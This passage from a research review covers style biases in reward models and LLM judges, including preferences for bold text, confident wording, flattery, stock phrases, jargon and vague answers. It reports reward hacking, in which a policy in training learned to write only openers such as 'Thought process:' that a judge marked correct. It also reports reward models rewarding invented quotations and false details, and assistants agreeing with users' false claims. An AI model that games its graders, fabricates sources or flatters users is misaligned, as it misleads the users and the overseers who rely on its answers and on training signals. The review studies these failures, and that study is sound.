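Later scores range from similar to much higher. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained the most successful models on 26 million curated preference pairs. The table also includes Shinoda and colleagues' result for the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM and a 2026 result from Wang, Donoway and Murfet, who trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on the older Skywork data.

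| Reward model | Year of result | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 2024 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B version | 2025 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama 3.1) | 2025 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-V2-8B, 40M version | 2025 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
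| Gemma 2 9B, older Skywork data | 2026 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 2026 | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 |

SOLAR's results show why the Hard score should be read alongside the other two. SOLAR had the highest Hard score among the top 20 models in 2024, but it did worse on Easy than on Hard. This is probably because it favored shorter or plainer answers, which helps whenever the correct answer is the plainer one.

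INF-ORM's results show that a high score on another benchmark is weak evidence of how a reward model handles style. Shinoda and colleagues measured its accuracy at 96.6% on most of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, but only 52.4% on RM-Bench's Hard group. Zhang and colleagues had found that few RewardBench pairs test for a bold-text preference. In each of the benchmark's four categories, under 2% of pairs had bold text in the preferred answer but not in the other.

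Scores improved substantially in 2025. Skywork-V2-8B gets 86.5% of Hard comparisons right, and an experimental version trained on additional data gets 93.5%. The Qwen3 version, trained on the same 26 million pairs as Skywork-V2-8B, gets only 70.1%, so the data alone do not account for the result. The 8B model's overall score of 92.8% was still competitive a year later, when *Skill-RM* (2026) reported 91.5% for its own evaluator using the Qwen3.5-27B language model.

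Skywork-V2-8B is also the model that showed clear formatting preferences in the 2026 retest. The two findings are compatible, because a model that detects errors well will usually score the correct answer higher by more than a 0.39-point bonus for bold text. Style still has some effect on accuracy, which falls from 95.0% on Normal to 86.5% on Hard. When two answers are equally correct, as they often are in ordinary use, a small bonus can decide the ranking.

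### Five reward models before correction

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) reported scores for five open reward models before applying a correction for style. It tested them on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, which it calls RM-Bench-Hard, and on a new test set, Arena-StyleConflict. Most of the models date from 2024, so the results do not represent the best available ones.

| Reward model | RM-Bench-Hard, all | RM-Bench-Hard, chat only | Arena-StyleConflict |
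|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-1.7B version | 60.0 | 31.5 | 22.9 |
| GRM-3B | 48.9 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 16.5 | 20.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3 | 19.1 | 50.7 |
| GRM-8B | 50.9 | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| **Mean** | **52.5** | **26.1** | **32.8** |

The mean of 52.5% on RM-Bench-Hard combines very different scores across subjects. The five models averaged 84.7% in safety, 40.9% in mathematics, 32.4% in coding and 26.1% in chat. Distinguishing between a refusal and harmful instructions is apparently much easier for them than finding a factual error in a fluent answer.

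The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. RM-Bench's official method weights the four subjects equally, which would put the five-model mean at 46.0%. Liu, Miao and colleagues' figures match an average over all pairs, 73% of which are mathematics and safety. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* developers seem to have averaged the same way, because their 59.7% for the 1.7B model is close to the 60.0% here, while equal weighting would give 54.9%. Part of the apparent progress since 2024 may therefore come from the averaging, but this is unlikely to explain much of the rise from 46.6% to 86.5%.

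Liu, Miao and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from human votes instead of artificial rewrites. They started with about 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and kept English, single-turn conversations without code in which the voter had a clear favorite. They then looked for pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown, and sampled 1,000 in which the voter chose the shorter answer. A reward model is correct when it ranks the voter's choice higher.

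The five models agreed with the voter in only 32.8% of pairs on average. The other 67.2% are not necessarily errors, because the test set includes only pairs in which the voter rejected the more elaborate answer. If 60% of people would pick the more elaborate answer in every pair, the set would contain only the votes of the remaining 40%, and a reward model that always matched the majority would score 0%. The set therefore cannot show how often reward models depart from what most people want.

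The selection rule also makes the set test length more than formatting, because the longer answer may have the same amount of Markdown as the shorter one. InternLM2-7B scored highest on Arena-StyleConflict (50.7%) but second-lowest on RM-Bench-Hard's chat questions (19.1%). Its low chat score may result more from missing factual errors than from preferring elaborate answers.

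## Confident, hedging and flattering tone

Unlike bold text and lists, which only change how an answer looks, a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" also signals how far to trust the answer, so its value depends on whether the answer is right. It is a useful warning when the answer is wrong, but may lead readers to check needlessly when the answer is correct. Tests of hedging therefore need questions with known answers.

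### Why a fixed penalty goes wrong

Written as a formula, the standard that Fein and colleagues set for hedging is:

r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and deducts 0.4 points for any hedge. A direct correct answer scores 1.0, a hedged correct answer 0.6, a hedged wrong answer −0.4 and a direct wrong answer 0. The hedged wrong answer should score higher than the direct wrong answer, but it scores lower. If the deduction is 1.2 points, the hedged correct answer scores −0.2, which is below the direct wrong answer. A fixed bonus for hedging fails too, because it puts the hedged correct answer above the direct one. To reward hedging sensibly, a reward model has to score the same hedge differently depending on the answer it accompanies.

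If hedging lowers the reward for a correct answer by 0.4 points and raises it for a wrong one by 0.4, then during training the policy scores higher on average by hedging on questions it gets right less than half the time. With a fixed penalty for hedging, whether the answer is right or wrong, the policy scores best by sounding sure of everything.

Fein and colleagues apply their standard only to reward models with some ability at the task. A model that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones has no basis for rewarding expressions of doubt when they are warranted.

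### Adding "I'm not entirely sure"

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on about 27,000 questions from four benchmarks: grade-school math problems, MMLU exam questions, a mix of BigBench reasoning tasks, and PlausibleQA, which pairs factual questions with believable wrong answers. Each answer had a direct version, "The answer is ...", and a hedged version that put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of it.

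The first table gives the percentage of cases in which a hedged wrong answer outscored the same wrong answer stated directly. The percentage would be close to 100% for a reward model that detected the errors and followed the ordering.

| Reward model | Math | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama 3.1) | 0.7 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B version | 3.3 | 6.1 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
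| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B version | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 | 28.3 | 62.6 | 8.5 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 26.7 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 38.9 |

Fein and colleagues conclude that all the models prefer direct wrong answers. This holds for 19 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs, and the exception is the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA. The older DeBERTa model had the weakest preference on most of the benchmarks, so the problem persists in newer reward models.

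They also measured how often a correct answer beat a direct wrong one, with and without a hedge on the correct answer. They report that the hedge lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and their breakdown by model shows that they mean percentage points. The next table gives averages over the four benchmarks. Its figures for direct correct answers are the accuracy on hedged ones plus the reported drop.

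| Reward model | Correct answer direct | Correct answer hedged | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama 3.1) | 72.8 | 45.7 | 27.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B version | 76.2 | 53.1 | 23.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B version | 58.7 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 40.1 | 9.4 |
| **Mean** | **66.4** | **43.8** | **22.6** |

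The models' accuracy fell by about a third. In 15 of the 20 model-benchmark combinations, the direct wrong answer beat the hedged correct one more often than it lost. DeBERTa's drop is small partly because its accuracy was already near chance.

Favoring a direct answer over a hedged one may be reasonable when the reward model scores that answer as the best. Fein and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions on which a reward model had scored a wrong answer above the correct one. On these questions, a hedged version of the correct answer should score well. Yet Skywork-V2-8B scored the direct version above the hedged one in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On PlausibleQA, the AllenAI model showed the desired pattern, favoring the direct version in 84.6% of cases when its ranking was right but only 23.5% when its ranking was wrong. On the other three benchmarks, it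 favored the direct version in at least 82% of cases even when its ranking was wrong.

The hedge adds seven words, and several of these models also score wordy answers lower, so some of the penalty may be for the added words rather than the hedging. The test didn't include a neutral opening of the same length, which would have separated the two effects. The hedge also conveys almost no information. A reward model might better tolerate a more informative one, such as a sentence explaining that two sources disagree about a date.

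### Labels and numbers for confidence

Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. They then checked whether the favored label was higher on questions where the model had ranked the correct answer first. They measured this with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

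Before any correction, the correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-V2-8B, 0.27 for the AllenAI model, 0.18 for Skywork's Qwen3-8B version, 0.07 for its Qwen3-0.6B version and 0.00 for DeBERTa. Even the highest correlation is modest, since at 0.35 one ranking accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. The three Skywork models share a training recipe but have different correlations, which suggests that the base model matters.

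Skywork-V2-8B did best on the labels but had the second-largest drop in the hedging test. It evidently makes some sensible use of a label at the end of an answer but scores answers lower for a hedge at the start, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other. The correlation doesn't show how often a model favored "high" overall. Because the labeled answers were correct, it also doesn't show what would happen with wrong ones.

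An earlier experiment, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), also tested bad answers. The researchers took answer pairs from RewardBench and added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They compared two copies of the same answer, one ending in a random score from 7 to 10 and the other in a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, whether the answer was the benchmark's preferred or rejected one. When the preferred answer had the low confidence score and the rejected answer had the high one, the models gave the rejected answer the higher reward much more often than before.

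The instruction itself might have made the models favor confidence, so Leng and colleagues repeated the test without it. The preference weakened but remained. The reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and the answers were labeled "preferred" and "rejected" instead of "correct" and "wrong". Still, the two copies were otherwise identical, so neither length nor content can explain the result.

Leng and colleagues proposed this preference as a cause of overconfidence in trained assistants. Models trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave confidence scores near the top of the scale, while the versions before that training gave a wider spread of scores. But higher stated confidence does not always mean worse calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy). With Llama 3 8B, ordinary PPO reduced the average gap between the two in 9 of 12 comparisons with the starting model, and accuracy rose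 in all nine.

Another of their training runs tested the proposed cause more directly. Some of its training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high confidence scores could affect the policy directly. Calibration was worse than under ordinary PPO in 9 of the 12 comparisons. This supports their explanation, although the prompts also differed between the runs.

One of their remedies changes the reward calculation. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer, and then applies this formula:

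adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer alone, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With s = 0, the reward is m, whatever the answer's quality. With s = 1, it is 2r − m, which doubles the answer's distance from the average. Stating high confidence therefore raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one.

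If correct answers score above average and wrong ones below, this rule satisfies Fein and colleagues' ordering, with the two hedged answers tied when s = 0. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, Llama 3's average calibration gap was 4.6 percentage points with this rule and 17.3 with ordinary PPO, while accuracy was 77.0% and 76.4%, respectively. The rule's weak point is its assumption about scores, because when a reward model overrates a nicely formatted wrong answer, the rule gives the policy extra reward for being confident in it.

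Their other remedy trains the reward model further, on copies of preferred and rejected answers with high and low confidence scores. The loss function favors high confidence on preferred answers and low on rejected ones. Because a rejected answer can still be correct, Leng and colleagues dropped pairs with similar quality ratings from the datasets that had ratings. The retrained models favored low confidence on rejected answers, but they also favored high confidence on preferred answers less strongly, so part of the gain came from favoring confidence less in general.

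### Do human raters make the same mistake?

Reward models learn from people's choices, and two older studies suggest that people are partly responsible for the models' preferences in tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each text, and the researchers annotated a subset of 300 examples for comparison.

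The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. Compared with texts written without a tone instruction, cautious texts had a higher error rate by the crowdworkers' estimate but a lower one by the researchers'. Cautious wording apparently made the crowdworkers suspicious. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

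Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. Besides changing the tone, asking for caution raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers had to exclude the refusals from the main comparison. Across all the texts, perceived assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but the researchers leave open which causes which, since a good answer may simply seem more assertive.

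Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the preference datasets used to train assistants and concluded that human annotators are biased against expressions of uncertainty. They attributed the overconfidence of 2023 assistants largely to training on such feedback.

They also studied how users respond to confident and hedged wording. Twenty-five participants saw hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it opened with confident wording such as "I'm certain it's", and equally often when it opened with plain wording such as "The answer is". After a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Dropping "I'm certain" from an answer therefore does little to lower readers' confidence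 in it.

In a follow-up, other participants played 50 rounds with feedback after each one. Those whose system gave five confidently worded wrong answers during the first 20 rounds scored lower than those who played with a well-calibrated system. Their scores stayed lower in the later rounds, even though the system's wording was again a reliable guide to whether it was right.

### The case for direct answers

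There is a good argument for penalizing hedges. People ask questions to get answers, and an assistant that qualifies everything is tiresome and uninformative. Hedged answers also tend to be less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models from 2023 with four-option exam questions, answers that expressed certainty were correct 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed uncertainty. A rater who can't check the answers would do well to pick the confident one. The annotators' dislike of uncertainty could therefore be a reasonable response to limited information, and a reward model that copied it would be working as intended.

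Tests that control for correctness can separate this explanation from a penalty on hedged wording itself. When Fein and colleagues compare two wrong answers, both versions give the same answer, so the confident one is no more accurate. The link between confidence and accuracy in the training data may well explain why a reward model favors the confident version, but the preference is still mistaken. The error is more serious in the comparison with a hedged correct answer, where the reward model scores a wrong answer above the right one.

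Their ordering also lets developers score a direct correct answer as far above a hedged correct one as they like, but it doesn't allow the same advantage for a direct wrong answer, which users are likely to rely on.

How much a reward model should penalize a hedge on a correct answer depends on the use. In Zhou and colleagues' game, relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up earned nothing. Under those rules, a hedge is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. If relying on a wrong answer lost nine points, as it might for a question about drug doses, the threshold would be 90%. A general-purpose reward model scores answers to both kinds of question, so no single level of directness suits them all.

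### Positive and flattering wording

Flattery became a public issue with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The word "sycophancy" often covers two different faults: agreeing with a user's false claim, which is a fault of content, and using praise and a cheerful tone, which can accompany an accurate answer. The five reward models in Fein and colleagues' study sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

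The evidence on cheerfulness alone is thin. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied the same OpenAssistant DeBERTa model in *SEAL*, using a 1% sample of a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 preference pairs. They used Mistral 7B, a small language model, to reword the texts and GPT-4 Turbo to label their tone and other qualities before and after. Rewording reduced the reward model's agreement with the original human choices from 74% to 71%.

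Of the qualities tracked, only changes in tone had a statistically significant link to the reward model no longer agreeing with people. The odds of it no longer agreeing were 1.13 times as high if the human-preferred answer became less positive, and 1.12 times as high if the rejected answer became more positive. Both results suggest a small preference for positive wording. If the model stopped agreeing with people on 10% of pairs when the tone stayed the same, an odds ratio of 1.13 would raise that to about 11.2%.

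Revel and colleagues say the result shows that rewriting entries to sound more positive increases the risk of disagreement. But the rewriting prompt, which appears in an earlier version, *SEAL* (2024), specified only changes to vocabulary and grammar, so the shifts in tone were by-products. According to the appendix, tone labels from two other language models also often differed from GPT-4 Turbo's, in the worst case with no correlation at all. Given these problems and the old reward model, the study offers at most a hint that a more positive tone has this effect.

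Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery more directly. One of their 100 opinion questions asked whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For the first of RATE's two rewrites, they told GPT-4o to make an answer more agreeable, without overdoing it, by validating the user's view and echoing the user's language. The second rewrite removed the agreeable language.

The three older LLM judges mentioned earlier chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Only one of the judges, GPT-4o, had made the edits.

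"About half" could mean that people were indifferent or that they disagreed with one another. The raters' agreement figures suggest little consensus on individual pairs. After Bharadwaj and colleagues removed ties and three-way splits, agreement averaged 74.1%, where a unanimous vote counts as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. That implies unanimity on only about 22% of the remaining pairs, close to the 25% expected if each of three raters had flipped a coin. The judges' strong preference for flattery therefore did not reflect a preference that the raters shared.

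The four reward models favored flattery no more than people did, and slightly less on average. They disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, but much of that figure probably reflects noise in the majority vote, since the raters agreed so little with one another. On this test, flattery was a problem for the LLM judges but not clearly for the reward models. A reward model could still pick up a preference for flattery if a developer used such a judge to label its preference pairs.

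Opinion questions also make it hard to say what the right score would be. Validating a user's view of modern art changes an answer's position as well as its tone, and there is no answer key for judging whether that is an improvement. A cleaner test would add praise to factual answers already known to be right or wrong without changing their claims, just as the hedging test added expressions of doubt.

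## Stock phrases, jargon and vague wording

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores that ten open reward models gave to every possible one-token answer to a question. Researchers can test only a few versions of praise and hedges, because these take at least a phrase.

### Scoring every one-token answer

The main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Christian and colleagues submitted every token in each reward model's fixed vocabulary as the whole answer and ranked the tokens by score. These vocabularies contain words, word fragments, emojis and scraps of computer code, with about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. Testing every token meant the researchers didn't have to guess beforehand which words might matter, and it guaranteed that the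 top token was the highest-scoring one-token answer.

Two small reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, and the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers in safety training data.

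Most of these differences concern what the word means, but some concern only how it looks. The Llama model gave "LOVE" 3.25 points, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28. The gap between "LOVE" and "love" corresponds to a 72% predicted chance that "LOVE" is preferred. Capitals don't always raise the score, since the same model scored "freedom" slightly above "Freedom".

The researchers also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "depends" and "impossible", so the second ranking was not simply the reverse of the first. When asked for the best thing, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. For the worst thing, this pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal individually.

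Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This could be because pleasant words are more common in English, so Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was. The link was still significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suggest that a preference for common words may contribute to the generic writing of released assistants, but they didn't train an assistant to test this.

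The human ranking used for comparison came from a website whose visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The reward models' rankings had an average correlation with it of 0.29 (Kendall's τ), which means ordering two items the same way about 65% of the time. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not.

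### From one token to a full reply

A one-token answer has no opening, closing or sentence structure, so the scan can't detect most of what people call style. The scan also rates each word as a complete answer, and a word that would be a poor answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?" might still raise the score of a paragraph about tax law. To test whether a reward model favors an overused word such as "delve", researchers would need to add it to full replies and leave the rest unchanged.

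Scoring every possible sequence of even a few tokens would take too much computation, so Christian and colleagues used a search that starts from a filler string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For the small Gemma model, it found "LOVE" enclosed in the double asterisks that mark bold text, which scored 9.05, compared with 4.56 for "LOVE" alone. This fits the preference for bold text in other reward models, though it is a single example from a search for extreme scores. Emojis were also common in the high-scoring sequences.

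The longer results hardly read like natural writing. The best answer found to "What is the best thing ever?" ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" An assistant is unlikely to produce that, partly because of the KL penalty.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) extended the scan to 54 versions of the question. The Llama-based models again leaned toward words about achievement and the Gemma-based ones toward words about relationships. The paper presents its searches for longer sequences as preliminary evidence that one-token findings carry over to longer text. That is reasonable for broad themes such as love and freedom, but the searches did not repeat the framing tests, so it is unclear whether framing effects appear in ordinary replies.

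### Phrases and spacing that Skywork-V2-8B rewards

The automated search by Wang and colleagues used full replies. For 10 of its 17 final candidates, the reward model's preference and the judge's dislike were both significant, meaning that each held for at least two of the three rewriters at a threshold of 1%.

The table shows seven candidates that mainly concern wording or layout. The reward and judge figures are averages over the three rewriters.

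| Feature | Prompts | Change in reward | Judge picks it | Significant for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.92 | 50% | Reward model only |
| Opening with a claim to offer objective analysis without political bias | Political opinions | +1.27 | 39% | Both |
| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.21 | 13% | Both |
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.16 | 2% | Both |
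| Short explanations in parentheses | AI consciousness | +1.72 | 34% | Both |
| Claim to "continuously learn" | AI consciousness | +0.79 | 12% | Both |
| Terms from cognitive psychology | AI consciousness | +0.96 | 24% | Judge only |

The judge split evenly on "Hope this helps!", which is reasonable for a harmless phrase. But the reward model scored the version with the phrase 0.92 points higher. That corresponds to a 72% predicted preference, which is large for three words that add nothing to a debugging answer.

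The political disclaimer is less obviously a flaw. Many of the answers already declined to give an opinion, and some readers may like being told that the assistant is trying to be neutral. The judge's preference against the disclaimer was statistically clear but mild, and Wang and colleagues collected no human votes that could settle whether it is a flaw.

The quotations are worse because they make an answer less truthful. The prompts asked about plausible events that had not happened, and the rewriter made up the source's words. In one example, the original answer said it couldn't verify a rumor about a video game. The rewrite put almost the same sentence in quotation marks and attributed it to the game's studio.

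Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was a special case of a broader preference. They had the rewriters add specific, believable but false details about the supposed event, without changing whether the answer refused or complied. The reward rose by 2.52 points, but the judge picked the altered version only 16% of the time. The wording can't be separated from the content here, because the details that make an answer sound informed also make it false.

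Triple spacing, which the search reached from a typo in one sampled answer, changes no words. Wang and colleagues tested it on all 20 topics and found that it clearly raised the average score on 11 and clearly lowered it on seven. On the other two, how-to guides and emotional support, the effect was too small to tell whether it raised or lowered the score.

They observe that the preference appears mostly in conversational prompts that call for plain text. The losses on Python questions (−2.20), web pages (−1.21) and math problems (−1.42) fit this observation. The loss on short explanations of scientific concepts (−2.34) does not, because those also call for plain text, and nobody has explained the pattern.

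Some of these features may never appear in an assistant's answers, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy writes. None of the sampled answers ended with "Hope this helps!" or used triple spaces before the rewriters added them.

### Opening phrases

The effect of a stock opening on Skywork-V2-8B's scores depends on what the opening says. Openings such as "Sure" or "Certainly" lowered its scores by 0.48 points on Wang and colleagues' broad mix of prompts and by 0.86 on how-to guides. The hedge that Fein and colleagues put at the start of answers also lowered its scores, but a disclaimer about political bias raised them.

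*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a small example of how an answer's opening words affect its score. It uses a reward model based on Qwen3-32B and trained to give meaningful scores partway through a text. When the question was the capital of Italy, the answer "Rome" received the highest final score. With "It is Rome", the score fell during the first two words and rose sharply at "Rome". One question can't establish a general preference for answers without filler, but the result agrees with the penalties for "Sure".

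The openings with the largest effects are sentences about the writer's identity. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put sentences such as "I am a woman." before otherwise unchanged answers. In one test, they trained a Llama 2 7B reward model on answers from a Reddit forum for legal advice, with upvotes as the measure of preference. The model scored an answer higher with "I am a woman." than without it in 98.8% of cases, and higher with "I am a man." than without it in 93%.

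These percentages come from pairs with identical answers, so they don't show how large the bonus is. Kumar and colleagues also tested pairs with different answers. The model picked the forum's preferred answer in 79% of the unmodified pairs. Adding "I am a woman." to the start of only the less popular answer reduced this to about 61%.

Reward models trained on several Reddit forums shared the preference, whereas those trained on Anthropic's dataset of machine-written answers favored answers with no identity sentence. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a personal statement looks unnatural in a machine's answer. The Reddit-trained models favored every identity sentence over none, so part of the effect may be a preference for any personal opening. The study included no neutral sentence, such as "I am a teacher.", which would have helped to separate this preference from the effect of the particular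 identity. Its reward models are also old by current standards.

An LLM judge can reward an opening phrase with no answer after it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy had begun to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct even though it had a reference answer to compare them with.

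The researchers then submitted such openers, and bare punctuation, as answers to questions from five test sets. On one set of mixed subjects, these were the shares that each judge marked correct:

| Judge | "Thought process:" | A single space |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 9.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 0.0% |

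Llama 3 accepted a blank response about as often as an opener, so it was failing to reject empty answers in general. For Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, the opener itself seems to have increased the error rate. The two strongest judges rarely made this error on this set, although o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time on another. Zhao and colleagues also found that removing the question from the judge's prompt, so that the judge compared the response only with the reference answer, greatly reduced the errors.

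### Jargon

The measured effect of jargon can depend a lot on the rewriter. In the table of Skywork-V2-8B's preferences, psychology terms raised the reward by 2.22 points when GPT-5-mini made the edits, but by only 0.42 and 0.24 with the other two rewriters.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested jargon on the same 100 Chatbot Arena questions that they used to test lists. GPT-4o first rewrote each answer with specialist terms for a technically proficient audience, then rewrote the result in simple language for non-experts. In the paper's example, the plain sentence says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version uses the term "hemodynamic homeostasis".

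The human majority picked the jargon version in only about 21% of pairs. The four reward models picked it 47.5% of the time on average, so they were nearly indifferent to jargon that people disliked.

The reward models' miscalibration rate was above 50%. Random choices with the same skew rates would disagree with people's on about 48% of pairs, so the reward models predicted people's choices no better than chance. The three raters were unanimous on only about 32% of the pairs without ties, compared with 25% expected by chance, but overall they clearly preferred plain language.

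The questions didn't say who was asking, and a doctor might prefer the technical account of blood pressure. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, the answer with jargon was chosen 54.4% of the time. On its own, that pattern would justify a bonus for jargon of only about 0.18 points.

### Vague wording

To study vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions about research on language processing, 78 of them written by people. GPT-4o rewrote each answer as a broad overview that sounded comprehensive but gave little detail. A second rewrite covered the most relevant aspect in more depth at roughly the same length, so a preference for longer answers should have had little effect.

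The reward models picked the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than the human judges did, and their miscalibration rate again exceeded 50%. The three older LLM judges also favored vague answers much more than people did.

The questions required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged the pairs themselves. They agreed with one another more than the raters of any other feature did, and were unanimous on about 57% of pairs. But they knew what the study was testing and could probably recognize the vague version, so their votes are weaker evidence than independent experts' votes would be.

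The two answers in the published example also differ in format. The specific one is ordinary prose, while the vague one is a series of labeled points, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". The same reward models strongly favored structured answers in the test of lists, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure. The example's question, about how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions, also invites a survey of the field, for which breadth is a merit.

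Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague answers may do well because they are harder to prove wrong. A rater has nothing specific to check in "Exercise supports health", but a claim that exercise lowers blood pressure by a certain amount can turn out to be false. If raters reject specific answers when they find such errors, a reward model could learn to score specific claims lower.

They offered this only as a possibility and did not test it. They counted vague answers among the chosen and rejected training examples, which can't show why raters chose them. The explanation also seems too weak on its own. Suppose raters prefer the specific answer unless they find an error in it, and they find one in 20% of cases. The specific answer would still win 80% of the time. Vague answers would win more often only if raters found errors in more than half of the specific ones. Hosking and colleagues'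 crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive texts, so raters probably don't find errors nearly that often.

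## Where the preferences come from and which of them people share

A reward model learns from labeled pairs of answers, so a preference for bold text or lists may come from the people or programs that labeled them. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each pattern appeared in the preferred and rejected answers of four large datasets. Chatbot Arena users labeled one dataset, GPT-4 labeled AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, and RLHFlow-Preference combines several open datasets with labels from different sources. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of preferred answers with the pattern, then the percentage of rejected ones.

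| Dataset | Labels from | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 7.6 / 4.5 | 38.8 / 31.7 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 1.20 / 1.08 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 42.8 / 16.8 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 1.58 / 1.32 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 34.5 / 27.9 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 3.17 / 2.32 |
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed | 2.4 / 1.7 | 15.0 / 10.8 | 0.49 / 0.61 | 2.15 / 1.89 |

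Bold text and lists were more common among the preferred answers in every dataset. When only one answer in a pair had bold text, that answer won at least 63% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 72% in AlpacaEval, 58% in RLHFlow-Preference and 55% in UltraFeedback. For lists, the minimum was between 55% and 58% in all four. These figures are minimums because the totals for each dataset may include an unknown number of pairs in which both answers had the formatting. Those pairs can't show a preference for it, and excluding them would raise the percentages.

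Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 answer pairs from the Skywork data used to train their four reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured as a list, it was labeled the better one 65.5% of the time. The researchers describe the labels as human choices, but the collection combines several datasets, and some of its labels may come from language models.

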